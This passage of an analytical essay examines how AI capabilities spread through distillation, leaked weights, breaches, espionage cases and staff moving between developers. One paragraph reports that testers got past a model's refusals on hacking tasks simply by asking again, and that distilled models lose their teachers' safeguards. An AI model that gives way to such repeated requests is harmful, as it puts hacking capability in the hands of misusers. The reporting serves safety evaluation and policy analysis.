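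Distillation is a more likely explanation for newer models, but it is hard to say how much it added. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July. On Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public, so it matched a closed model from about late April and had not caught up with Fable 5. Perhaps Moonshot had too little time, or distillation passed on only some of Fable 5's abilities. K3 might have been further behind without any distilled data, but only Moonshot could test that.

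Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company made a discovery. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which is widely thought to have led to o1. If that is right, OpenAI's research was more than a year ahead of R1, though DeepSeek matched the product in only four months. Some of DeepSeek's own work also dates from before o1, so neither interval measures how long DeepSeek took to copy the idea.

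The routes also reinforce each other. A rival might see that a product is possible, read papers about similar techniques, find the missing steps itself and then use a stronger model's answers to improve the result. Removing any one of these might delay it by a month or a year. DeepSeek's test on the 32-billion-weight model is one of the few cases in which a developer compared two routes directly, and the result applies to a small model with a good teacher. A frontier developer has no stronger teacher to copy, so it still needs the training method.

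The short lag is not evidence that anyone stole weights, and it does not require a leak of secret methods, because public knowledge, independent work and access to a rival's product may well be enough to explain it. A developer could protect its weights and research perfectly and still lose much of its lead by selling access to the model.

### Whether danger and safeguards carry over

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities could spread without them. It reports no test of this, but the reasoning is sound. A student model learns from the teacher's answers. If its developer asks only for help with coding, those answers will contain few refusals, and the developer has good reason to delete any that appear. The teacher's other protections, such as filters and account monitoring, are not in those answers, so the student can't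 learn them.

Some evidence suggests that distillation can also weaken the safeguards a student model already has. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a distilled version of R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it was built from. R1 was a poorly protected teacher, so this does not show what would happen with Claude as the teacher. The loss may come from learning to reason at length rather than from anything specific to the teacher. But a Chinese developer can add its own safety training after distillation, so the model's safeguards depend in practice on how much the developer chooses to add. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

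Dangerous abilities probably spread more easily in some fields than in others. The developers accused of distillation mostly asked American models for help with coding, reasoning and tool use. Hacking requires the same skills, so a student model could get better at it without ever seeing an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from one of the accused companies, Z.AI, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Nobody outside Z.AI can say how much of this ability came from American models.

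Biological weapons are different, because a well-guarded teacher refuses the relevant questions and its answers about code contain little virology. A student would have to get that knowledge from its own training data, or its developer would have to bypass the teacher's safeguards. The student might still become more dangerous by learning to reason better about facts it already has. No published experiment seems to have measured this by training the same base model with and without a strong teacher's harmless answers and then testing both on hazardous tasks.

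## Case reports: known leaks of weights and of methods

Release dates show when a rival caught up, but not what it took or from whom. Case reports are more useful for this because they usually identify a file, a person and a date. However, there are few of them, and for most of the leaked methods they don't show what happened after the material left the developer. Leaked weights are easier to follow because the people who downloaded them worked on them in public.

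### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It published a paper on how it trained them and let researchers apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the files stayed in circulation.

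The four models had about 118 billion weights between them. At two bytes each, that comes to roughly 235 gigabytes, which would take a little over five hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection. Meta had used about a million hours of processor time to train the largest model alone. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would have cost around $2 million.

Anyone could now get the weights, and people quickly put them to use. In Meta's own tests, the model with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Three days later, a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The team had spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 example instructions and answers,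 and less than $100 to train on them. In the team's blind comparisons, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model that wrote its examples, though the test was small and used simple requests.

The Stanford researchers had obtained the weights from Meta with permission. The leak allowed people without permission to post-train the model too, and within days a hobbyist had published a version of the post-training that ran on a single gaming card. This is an early example of weights and cheap post-training multiplying each other's effect. The hobbyists could already read how Meta had trained LLaMA, but they could not have paid to train it themselves.

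Because Meta had published its recipe, the case also allows a rough comparison between the two routes. In April, the company Together released 1.2 trillion tokens of text collected to follow Meta's description of its training data. Researchers at Berkeley used this text to train their own models, called OpenLLaMA, partly on chips that Google provided. By the middle of June, they had finished versions with 7 and 13 billion weights that performed about as well as Meta's on most tests. They did not attempt the largest model. A capable university group with the recipe and free chips therefore needed less than four months after Meta's paper to roughly match the smaller models that others had downloaded in an evening.

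In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta with concerns about fraud, malware and harassment. No severe harm from the leaked files is publicly known, and models of that generation were probably too weak to help much with a weapon. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, so the leak gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early.

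### Miqu, 2024

On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion weights, called Miqu, to Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, a model the French company Mistral offered only as an online service. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and added that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden sign of its origin.

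Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights were public. Anyone who downloaded Miqu could use the improved model, but the leak did not include the training method, so they could not improve another model in the same way.

The leaker had shared only compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware but are awkward to train further. Within days, another user converted one back to an ordinary format, and hobbyists began building modified versions. Some users reported that Miqu came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. The advantage of having Miqu did not last long, because Meta published the weights of Llama 3, a generally better model, 81 days after the leak.

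Both leaks came from copies that the developers had given to outsiders, so nobody had to break into the developers' systems. Meta had sent LLaMA to a large number of researchers, and Mistral had given Miqu to customers. Developers who share weights this way depend on the recipients not to leak them.

### Thefts of closed weights

Intruders have stolen closed weights at least once, from a small company. NovelAI, which sells tools for generating stories and pictures, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, somebody broke into its code repositories, and a torrent of its source code and image models soon appeared. Hobbyists built many later generators of anime-style pictures partly from the stolen models. NovelAI had built its image generator on the public Stable Diffusion model, so here too the thief obtained public weights that a company had trained further in private.

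As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed language model. The US agencies' accusations against Chinese developers in September were about distillation. All three leaks above became known because somebody wanted to give the weights away, but a government that stole a frontier model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

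### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. *The New York Times* reported the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

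OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They decided this because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Neither reason concerns how useful the stolen information would be to someone building a model, though both are sensible things to consider after a breach.

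Almost nothing else is public. The hacker may have read about ideas that OpenAI later published, or ideas that never worked, and it isn't known whether he or she passed anything on. Several companies matched GPT-4 within about a year of its release in March 2023, but they could also draw on their own research, published papers and new employees who had worked elsewhere, so nobody outside those companies could isolate the effect of a few forum posts.

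After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for guarding methods appears in the theory section, sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for sharing information outside the company. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. He had seen OpenAI's security from inside, but he was in a dispute with the company when he published his essays.

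### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best publicly documented theft of AI know-how was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He took designs for the machines Google uses to train models, rather than training methods. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. They also described software that lets the chips communicate and software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer.

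Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors told the jury that he copied the documents into a notes app and turned them into PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In that period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that when investors asked for more technical detail, he copied more documents.

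Only Ding is certain to have received the files. His lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." The government's expert witnesses testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" of a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to develop. Both statements can be true, because the lawyer described what Ding did with the files and the experts described what a capable company could have done with them. No public evidence shows that Zhisuan built such a supercomputer.

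Zhisuan would have needed far more than documents to make the chips. A chip design is useful only to someone who can get a factory to make the chip, and export controls limit which factories will make advanced chips for Chinese customers. The software for running thousands of chips together might have been easier to use, with whatever chips Zhisuan could buy. Patel and Han pointed out that efficiency estimates barely capture this kind of method.

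Ding's lawyers also argued that Google had not kept the material secret. They said more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, some carried no confidentiality notice, and Google had already disclosed some of the information in patents. The jury was not persuaded. But if the 160,000 figure is right, even Google, with its large security staff, was treating valuable designs as ordinary internal documents.

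### How the Ding case ended

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Economic espionage is a more serious crime, in which the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts. The government called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

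In June, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft verdicts, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). In August, he threw out the seven espionage counts because the government had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge saw no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, and he thought the evidence showed only that, by late 2023, Ding hoped to make money from it (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft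 Trial*).

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Reports differ on the fine, which is $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

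The US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities in October. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the others as MiraclePlus (an investor in Chinese start-ups), two of its funds, and a partnership that one of the funds owns. The law behind the sanctions covers those who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets. The sanctions are an accusation against these investors and do not establish that any of them saw a Google document.

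A conviction is also weaker evidence of spread than it may seem, because the law punishes the taking of secrets and prosecutors need not prove that a rival learned anything. Before the trial, Ding argued that economic espionage requires disclosing the secrets, which he said he had never managed to do. The judge rejected this reading of the law, according to Courthouse News.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

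In October 2026, OpenAI found a hidden recording device in a conference room at its San Francisco headquarters. The company identified an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, as the person who had put it there, fired him and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, has not stood trial, and what follows is the prosecution's account unless otherwise noted.

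He allegedly plugged the device into a USB port on the back of a television and set it up not to appear in the television's settings. Executives often used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). Prosecutors also say that these discussions covered proprietary research and product plans (Compton and Casiano, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*, 2026). According to prosecutors, security camera footage from 5 October shows him planting the device.

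Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, the start of his parental leave. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact through 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and repeatedly asked him to join it. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. These contacts suggest a possible recipient, but the published allegations include no evidence that he sent anyone a recording.

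Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using the device to record conversations, but it is not publicly known what it captured, if anything. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations that a microphone could have picked up.

Alfozan is charged with illegal interception, which carries up to five years in prison, according to B.T.'s *Mand mistænkt for at ville aflytte OpenAI skal forblive anholdt* (2026). The charge does not require proof that he stole a secret. In a November motion, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of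 Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

On 19 October, a magistrate judge ordered him held as a flight risk, but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond. He was to pay $500,000, and three friends guaranteed the rest (AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia. They were due to argue the request on 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

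Even if the allegations are true, a recording of executives would probably reveal more about the company's priorities than about its engineering. That could still be valuable, because a rival who learned that a leading developer had committed most of its chips to one approach would know roughly what everyone learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1, but sooner. An experienced engineer who moved to a Saudi project would take much more practical knowledge with him, without needing any device, and trade-secret suits over departing staff are mostly about that kind of loss.

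### Source code and suppliers in 2026

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. An update included a debugging file that anyone could use to reconstruct the original source, about half a million lines. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release and said it exposed no customer data or credentials. Developers copied the code to public sites within hours, and some began rewriting it in other programming languages, while Anthropic sent takedown notices.

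The leaked code was Claude Code's scaffolding, and it contained neither Claude's weights nor the training recipe. Readers could study how a leading company gets its model to work for long stretches. They also found a feature that inserts fake tool descriptions into the agent's requests to spoil the data of anyone trying to distil Claude. Publicity makes such a defence less useful, because a distiller can look for the fakes and remove them.

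It is unclear whether the leak made anyone's models more capable. Users already had the program on their computers in a compressed form that a patient engineer could partly read. Hand-designed scaffolding also adds little to strong models on some tasks, according to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. The leak probably helped makers of rival coding agents more than it helped anyone train a model.

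The breach at Mercor, also in the spring of 2026, could be more important for training. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material for several leading AI developers. Attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program for connecting software to AI models, and Mercor confirmed it was one of many companies affected. A hacking group claimed to have taken around four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company. It is not publicly clear how much of the developers' training material the attackers obtained.

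Expert questions with reference answers and grading rules are neither weights nor, under the RAND team's definition, algorithmic insights. Yet they may be the scarcer ingredient, and DeepSeek published its method but not its training problems. A supplier works for several developers at once, so one breach can expose material from all of them. If a rival trained on stolen problems, its models would become better at those subjects, and outsiders would have little evidence of why.

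### What the record leaves out

How a case comes to light depends a great deal on what the thief wants to do with the material.

| Case | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | Somebody shared the files | About a day |
| LLaMA | Somebody shared the files | None |
| Miqu | Somebody shared the files; Mistral confirmed their origin | Three days to confirmation |
| OpenAI forum | Two people told a newspaper | More than a year |
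| Ding | Prosecutors charged him | About 22 months after the first uploads |
| OpenAI recorder | Prosecutors unsealed charges | Eight days after the footage |
| Claude Code | Outsiders noticed the file | Hours |

Weights that somebody gives away are almost certain to appear in the record, but stolen research notes may not. OpenAI knew about the forum intrusion for more than a year before the public did, and might never have disclosed it. In other cases the developer may not know about a theft, because a rival that uses a stolen idea looks just like one that thought of it independently.

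A small calculation shows how much the absence of a report should reassure anyone. Let *p* be the probability that a theft took place, as judged beforehand, and *d* the probability that a theft would become public if it had. If there is no report, the probability of a theft falls to

*p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

Suppose the probability of a leak before considering the lack of reports, *p*, is 20%. For a leaker who wants to share a model with the world, the probability that the leak would be reported, *d*, might be 90%, and a lack of reports lowers the probability of a leak to about 2%. For a spy who copies research notes, *d* might be 10%, and a lack of reports lowers the probability only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but no plausible value of *d* for secret copying would make a lack of reports strong evidence that no leak occurred.

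The same reasoning applies to weights when the thief is a state. A state would not post them online, so the best chance of discovery is that the developer notices the theft, perhaps through an unusually large data transfer. The developer would then have to tell the public, but it might be reluctant to, or an investigator might ask it not to. The record is therefore good evidence that nobody has posted a leading closed model on the internet, but much weaker evidence that no government has a stolen copy.

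Prosecutors and victims also have reasons to emphasise how valuable the stolen material was, and the government's claim that Ding spied for China's benefit failed on the evidence. He was also easy to catch. According to the indictment, Google learned in late December 2023 that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, and only then searched his network history and found a year of uploads. A professional spy would probably not have stored the files in a personal account and then publicly promoted the company that was going to use them.

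## Legal and hiring records: methods that move with staff

Linwei Ding committed a crime by copying Google's files, but an engineer who takes only general know-how to a new employer usually breaks no law. AI researchers change jobs often and tend to announce it. Companies sometimes sue when they suspect a departing employee took more than know-how, and the lawsuits make some of the evidence public.

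### What a departing researcher knows

A researcher who has spent two years on a leading developer's training team knows which methods the company uses and roughly why they work. A whole training pipeline is too long to memorise, but the researcher can describe its design to new colleagues, who then write their own version. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that algorithmic secrets are easy to remember and take only a sentence or two to pass on. He adds that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them.

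The researcher also remembers what failed. Suppose a team has 20 plausible ideas for fixing a training problem, and only one of them works. If the team tries them in random order, it needs 10.5 attempts on average. If a new colleague remembers 15 of the failures, five ideas remain and the average falls to three attempts. In this hypothetical case, knowing only about failures saves a rival most of the search. Such memories can also mislead, since an idea may have failed at the old company only because of a bug or the wrong settings.

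Judgement about what to try next is harder to describe than a particular secret and probably stays useful longer. Small tests are a poor guide to which methods will work in a large training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer, so an experienced researcher's judgement can save a lot of compute. A secret loses its value once others find it, but the researcher who found it may find another for the new employer.

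### Where the law draws the line

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law companies use to sue over trade secrets, defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A company breaks the law if it knowingly acquires a secret that someone obtained improperly, or uses or discloses it without permission. It can legally discover the same information independently or work it out from a product on sale.

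Employees who change jobs keep their general knowledge, skill and experience. A researcher who learned at one company how to keep reinforcement learning stable can use that skill at the next. The exact scoring rules for an unreleased model are probably a trade secret, even if the researcher knows them by heart. Washington State's Supreme Court held in 1999 that an employee who memorises confidential customer information is no freer to use it than one who copies it. Much of what an AI researcher knows lies between a general skill and a specific rule, and courts have had few chances to decide where the line is.

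Most leading American developers are based in California, which has refused since 1872 to enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Courts in some other states will block a move on the theory that the employee would inevitably disclose secrets in the new job. A California appeals court rejected this theory in 2002 because it would in effect create a noncompete agreement, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation in California. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also stops judges from restricting a person's new job only because of what they know.

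Other places are stricter. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, based in London, had noncompete agreements that kept some of its UK staff from joining rival companies for up to a year on full pay.

### Where people go

The venture capital firm SignalFire's 2025 *State of Talent Report* found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. About 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If those rates still hold, each of these companies loses at least a fifth of its new staff within two years. The ratios partly reflect Anthropic's rapid growth, since a company that is hiring quickly takes more people from other companies.

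Researchers from China do much of the work at American institutions. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022, treating them as representative of the top fifth of the field. Of those working in the United States, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Caixin Global's *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley's AI Race* (2025) describes engineers of Chinese descent as especially sought after. Most Chinese researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States in 2025.

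Movement in the other direction is smaller, but it includes senior people. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on OpenAI's agents, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025. DeepSeek depends much less on returning staff. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States, often at universities. Former employees of American frontier developers therefore probably did not bring DeepSeek most of its methods, although a few well-placed people could have contributed more than their number suggests.

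### Meta's recruits

In the summer of 2025, Meta spent heavily to recruit AI experts, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed users in April. In June, it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new research unit. Mark Zuckerberg then sent staff a list of eleven recruits, seven from OpenAI and the others mostly from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive told employees that only a few senior people had received offers close to that size.

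Zuckerberg described one of the recruits, Trapit Bansal, as a pioneer of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the method behind o1. DeepSeek had published its recipe for a similar model five months earlier, so Meta did not need to hire anyone for the basic idea. It presumably wanted what OpenAI had learned since, along with the judgement of people who had already built several such models. The high pay suggests that Meta expected a lot from the recruits, but it may also reflect a wish to weaken rivals, and talented people who knew no secrets would have been paid highly too.

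Even a sharp improvement in Meta's later models would not show how much capability the recruits brought with them. In the same year, Meta also planned to spend at least $66 billion, mostly on data centres and chips, and gained access to Scale's expertise in data. Some of the people it hired that summer left within weeks, including two who returned to OpenAI. Meta's experiment logs could show which methods it adopted after the recruits arrived and who proposed them, but outsiders can't see those logs.

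### xAI and Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He joined in February 2024 and had access to components across all of its technology, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system, then tried to hide this by renaming files and deleting his browser history and system logs. The same day, he received the last payment from selling about $7 million of his xAI shares, and three days later he resigned to join OpenAI.

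xAI also alleges that he admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. Li denies wrongdoing. The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, as he stated in court filings, and he has invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

In September 2025, a judge barred Li from any generative AI work at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the return or deletion of its material. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and he never started work there. There is no public evidence that any code he may have taken from xAI improved another company's models.

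In its complaint, xAI claimed that the material could save OpenAI and others billions of dollars and "years of engineering effort". This is hard to reconcile with xAI's own account of having built arguably the world's most advanced model in two years. A company already near the frontier would save only the time it would otherwise spend working out what xAI knew and it did not.

xAI's rise is in fact a better example of capability moving with staff than anything it accused Li of. In its reply to xAI's later lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that xAI's founders had come from rivals, including OpenAI itself, Google and Microsoft. They had a competitive model within about two years. They also had an enormous computing cluster and could read the published research, so their experience was not the only reason for the speed. But it is unlikely that a team with the same money and chips and no experience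 at a frontier developer would have done as well.

### The suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring away staff in order to obtain secrets. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Besides Li, xAI accused a second engineer of copying source code to his own device, and claimed that a finance executive had taken knowledge of how it builds data centres. A recruiter for OpenAI had contacted employees through the encrypted app Signal while some of them were downloading xAI material, as Beck Reed Riden relates.

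OpenAI replied that it had never asked for or received any xAI secrets. It requires new employees to agree not to bring confidential information from earlier jobs. xAI had suggested that a link the recruiter sent to Li led to cloud storage for stolen files. OpenAI published the emails and said the link led to a folder of pay and benefits documents where Li could not upload anything. According to OpenAI, the second engineer had deleted the files before he left xAI, and the finance executive had no contact with OpenAI until weeks after he resigned.

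In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI but let xAI try again. She found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that former employees had used stolen secrets in their new jobs, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). She also refused xAI's request for six months to look for evidence because xAI should have investigated before suing, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

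xAI's next version of the complaint focused on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted the techniques that Li understood. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She wrote that asking job candidates about their previous work is routine and does not imply a request for secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the Act does not forbid, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, explains. xAI has appealed.

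The ruling settles far more about liability than about the spread of methods. An engineer who gives a talk about past work can reveal, perhaps unintentionally, that an approach kept improving with more compute or that a popular one was a waste of time. The company hearing the talk learns this whether or not it hires the engineer. There is no public evidence that Li's talk revealed anything like this, and the dismissal came too early for anyone to find out.

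### Proving that a method was used

In older cases, a rival's product often revealed the theft. Beck Reed Riden cites a 2015 ruling that let Autodesk's suit against another software company go ahead because the two companies' programs had the same peculiar bugs. In 2019, a judge sided with WeRide, a self-driving car company, against a rival founded by WeRide's former chief executive. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, which WeRide's expert called impossible without copying. It had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide.

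Speed is much weaker evidence in AI. DeepSeek also took just under ten weeks to respond to o1, probably because it was already working on the problem. Outsiders can't tell whether a jump in a company's capabilities came from a new employee, a published paper or its own experiments.

A developer's code and experiment logs would show which optimiser or scoring rule it used to train a model, even if the developer doesn't fully understand how the model works. Beck Reed Riden attributes much of the difficulty in these cases to that lack of understanding, but the obstacle is access to the records. A company that sues can usually demand them only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and without them it may have little to put in the complaint.

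Companies continue to sue nonetheless. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes this to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other legal protection for AI technology. Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee over customer documents in September 2025, and Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026. The growing number of suits is poor evidence that more secrets are leaking, because where noncompete agreements are void, a trade-secret suit is also one of the few ways to discourage employees from leaving. OpenAI accused xAI of that motive when it asked the court for more than $1 million in legal fees, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

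### The lesson from nuclear weapons

Staff movement matters more when documents alone are not enough to pass on a method. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, is the classic argument that they are not enough for nuclear weapons design. Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully write down. In interviews, designers at American weapons laboratories explained that their computer programs only approximated what happens in a nuclear explosion. They needed judgement to know when to trust the results, and they acquired it over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests.

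MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that had help from earlier programmes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists built a close copy and tested it in 1949, about four years later, though Los Alamos had needed a little over two years to design the original. In 1947 Britain decided to build a bomb under William Penney, who had also worked at Los Alamos, and tested it in 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the skill is held by people, a world that stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons could partly forget how to make them.

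The history is less decisive than it looks. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could test a bomb, and having a blueprint did not remove that step. The British case is also ambiguous, since Penney brought the kind of experience that is supposed to matter. In AI terms, these countries had the method but were short of the equivalent of compute.

Tacit knowledge should matter less in AI than in bomb design. A copied program runs as it did for its author if the thief has similar computers, whereas two workshops can follow the same drawing and make different parts. AI researchers also get quick, cheap feedback, while American bomb designers have not had a full test since 1992. Berkeley researchers reproduced the core of DeepSeek's method on a small scale within days, with nobody from DeepSeek to teach them.

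This advantage shrinks as training runs grow. A frontier developer can afford only a few runs of the largest size, each lasting weeks or months, and an instability that never appears in a small test can ruin a large run. If gw is right that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, even a company with all its documents and most of its experts could lack the necessary skill. Someone who had already made a run of that size work would be very valuable to a rival, and files could not fully replace that person.

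*PostTrainBench* gives a rough measure of how much expertise matters. The AI agents it tested could draw on published methods but fell far short of the developers' own post-training. The developers also had much more data and compute, so skill explains only part of the gap. As AI agents take over more of the tuning and debugging, a rival should need fewer experienced people to make a stolen method work.

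Tacit knowledge may protect the public more when someone tries to use a dangerous model. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial may have lacked enough manual skill, which an AI company's former engineer can't supply either.

### What restrictions would cost

Safety methods move with people too. Jan Leike helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind, led safety research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024 to continue that research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as research into making AI systems do what people want, but it also turned text predictors into commercial products. A rule that kept capability research from moving would therefore have held back some safety research as well. Anthropic exists because a group of OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, were free to leave and start a competitor. They brought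 both an interest in safety and the ability to build a frontier model.

Restrictions would also burden employees who have taken nothing. OpenAI complained that xAI's lawsuit named several former colleagues without accusing them of wrongdoing. Brundage warns that researchers may leave for a competitor, or for another country, if security becomes too inconvenient. He also thinks it would be unworkable to require security clearances for everyone at frontier developers, as nuclear laboratories do, because many essential staff are not American citizens.

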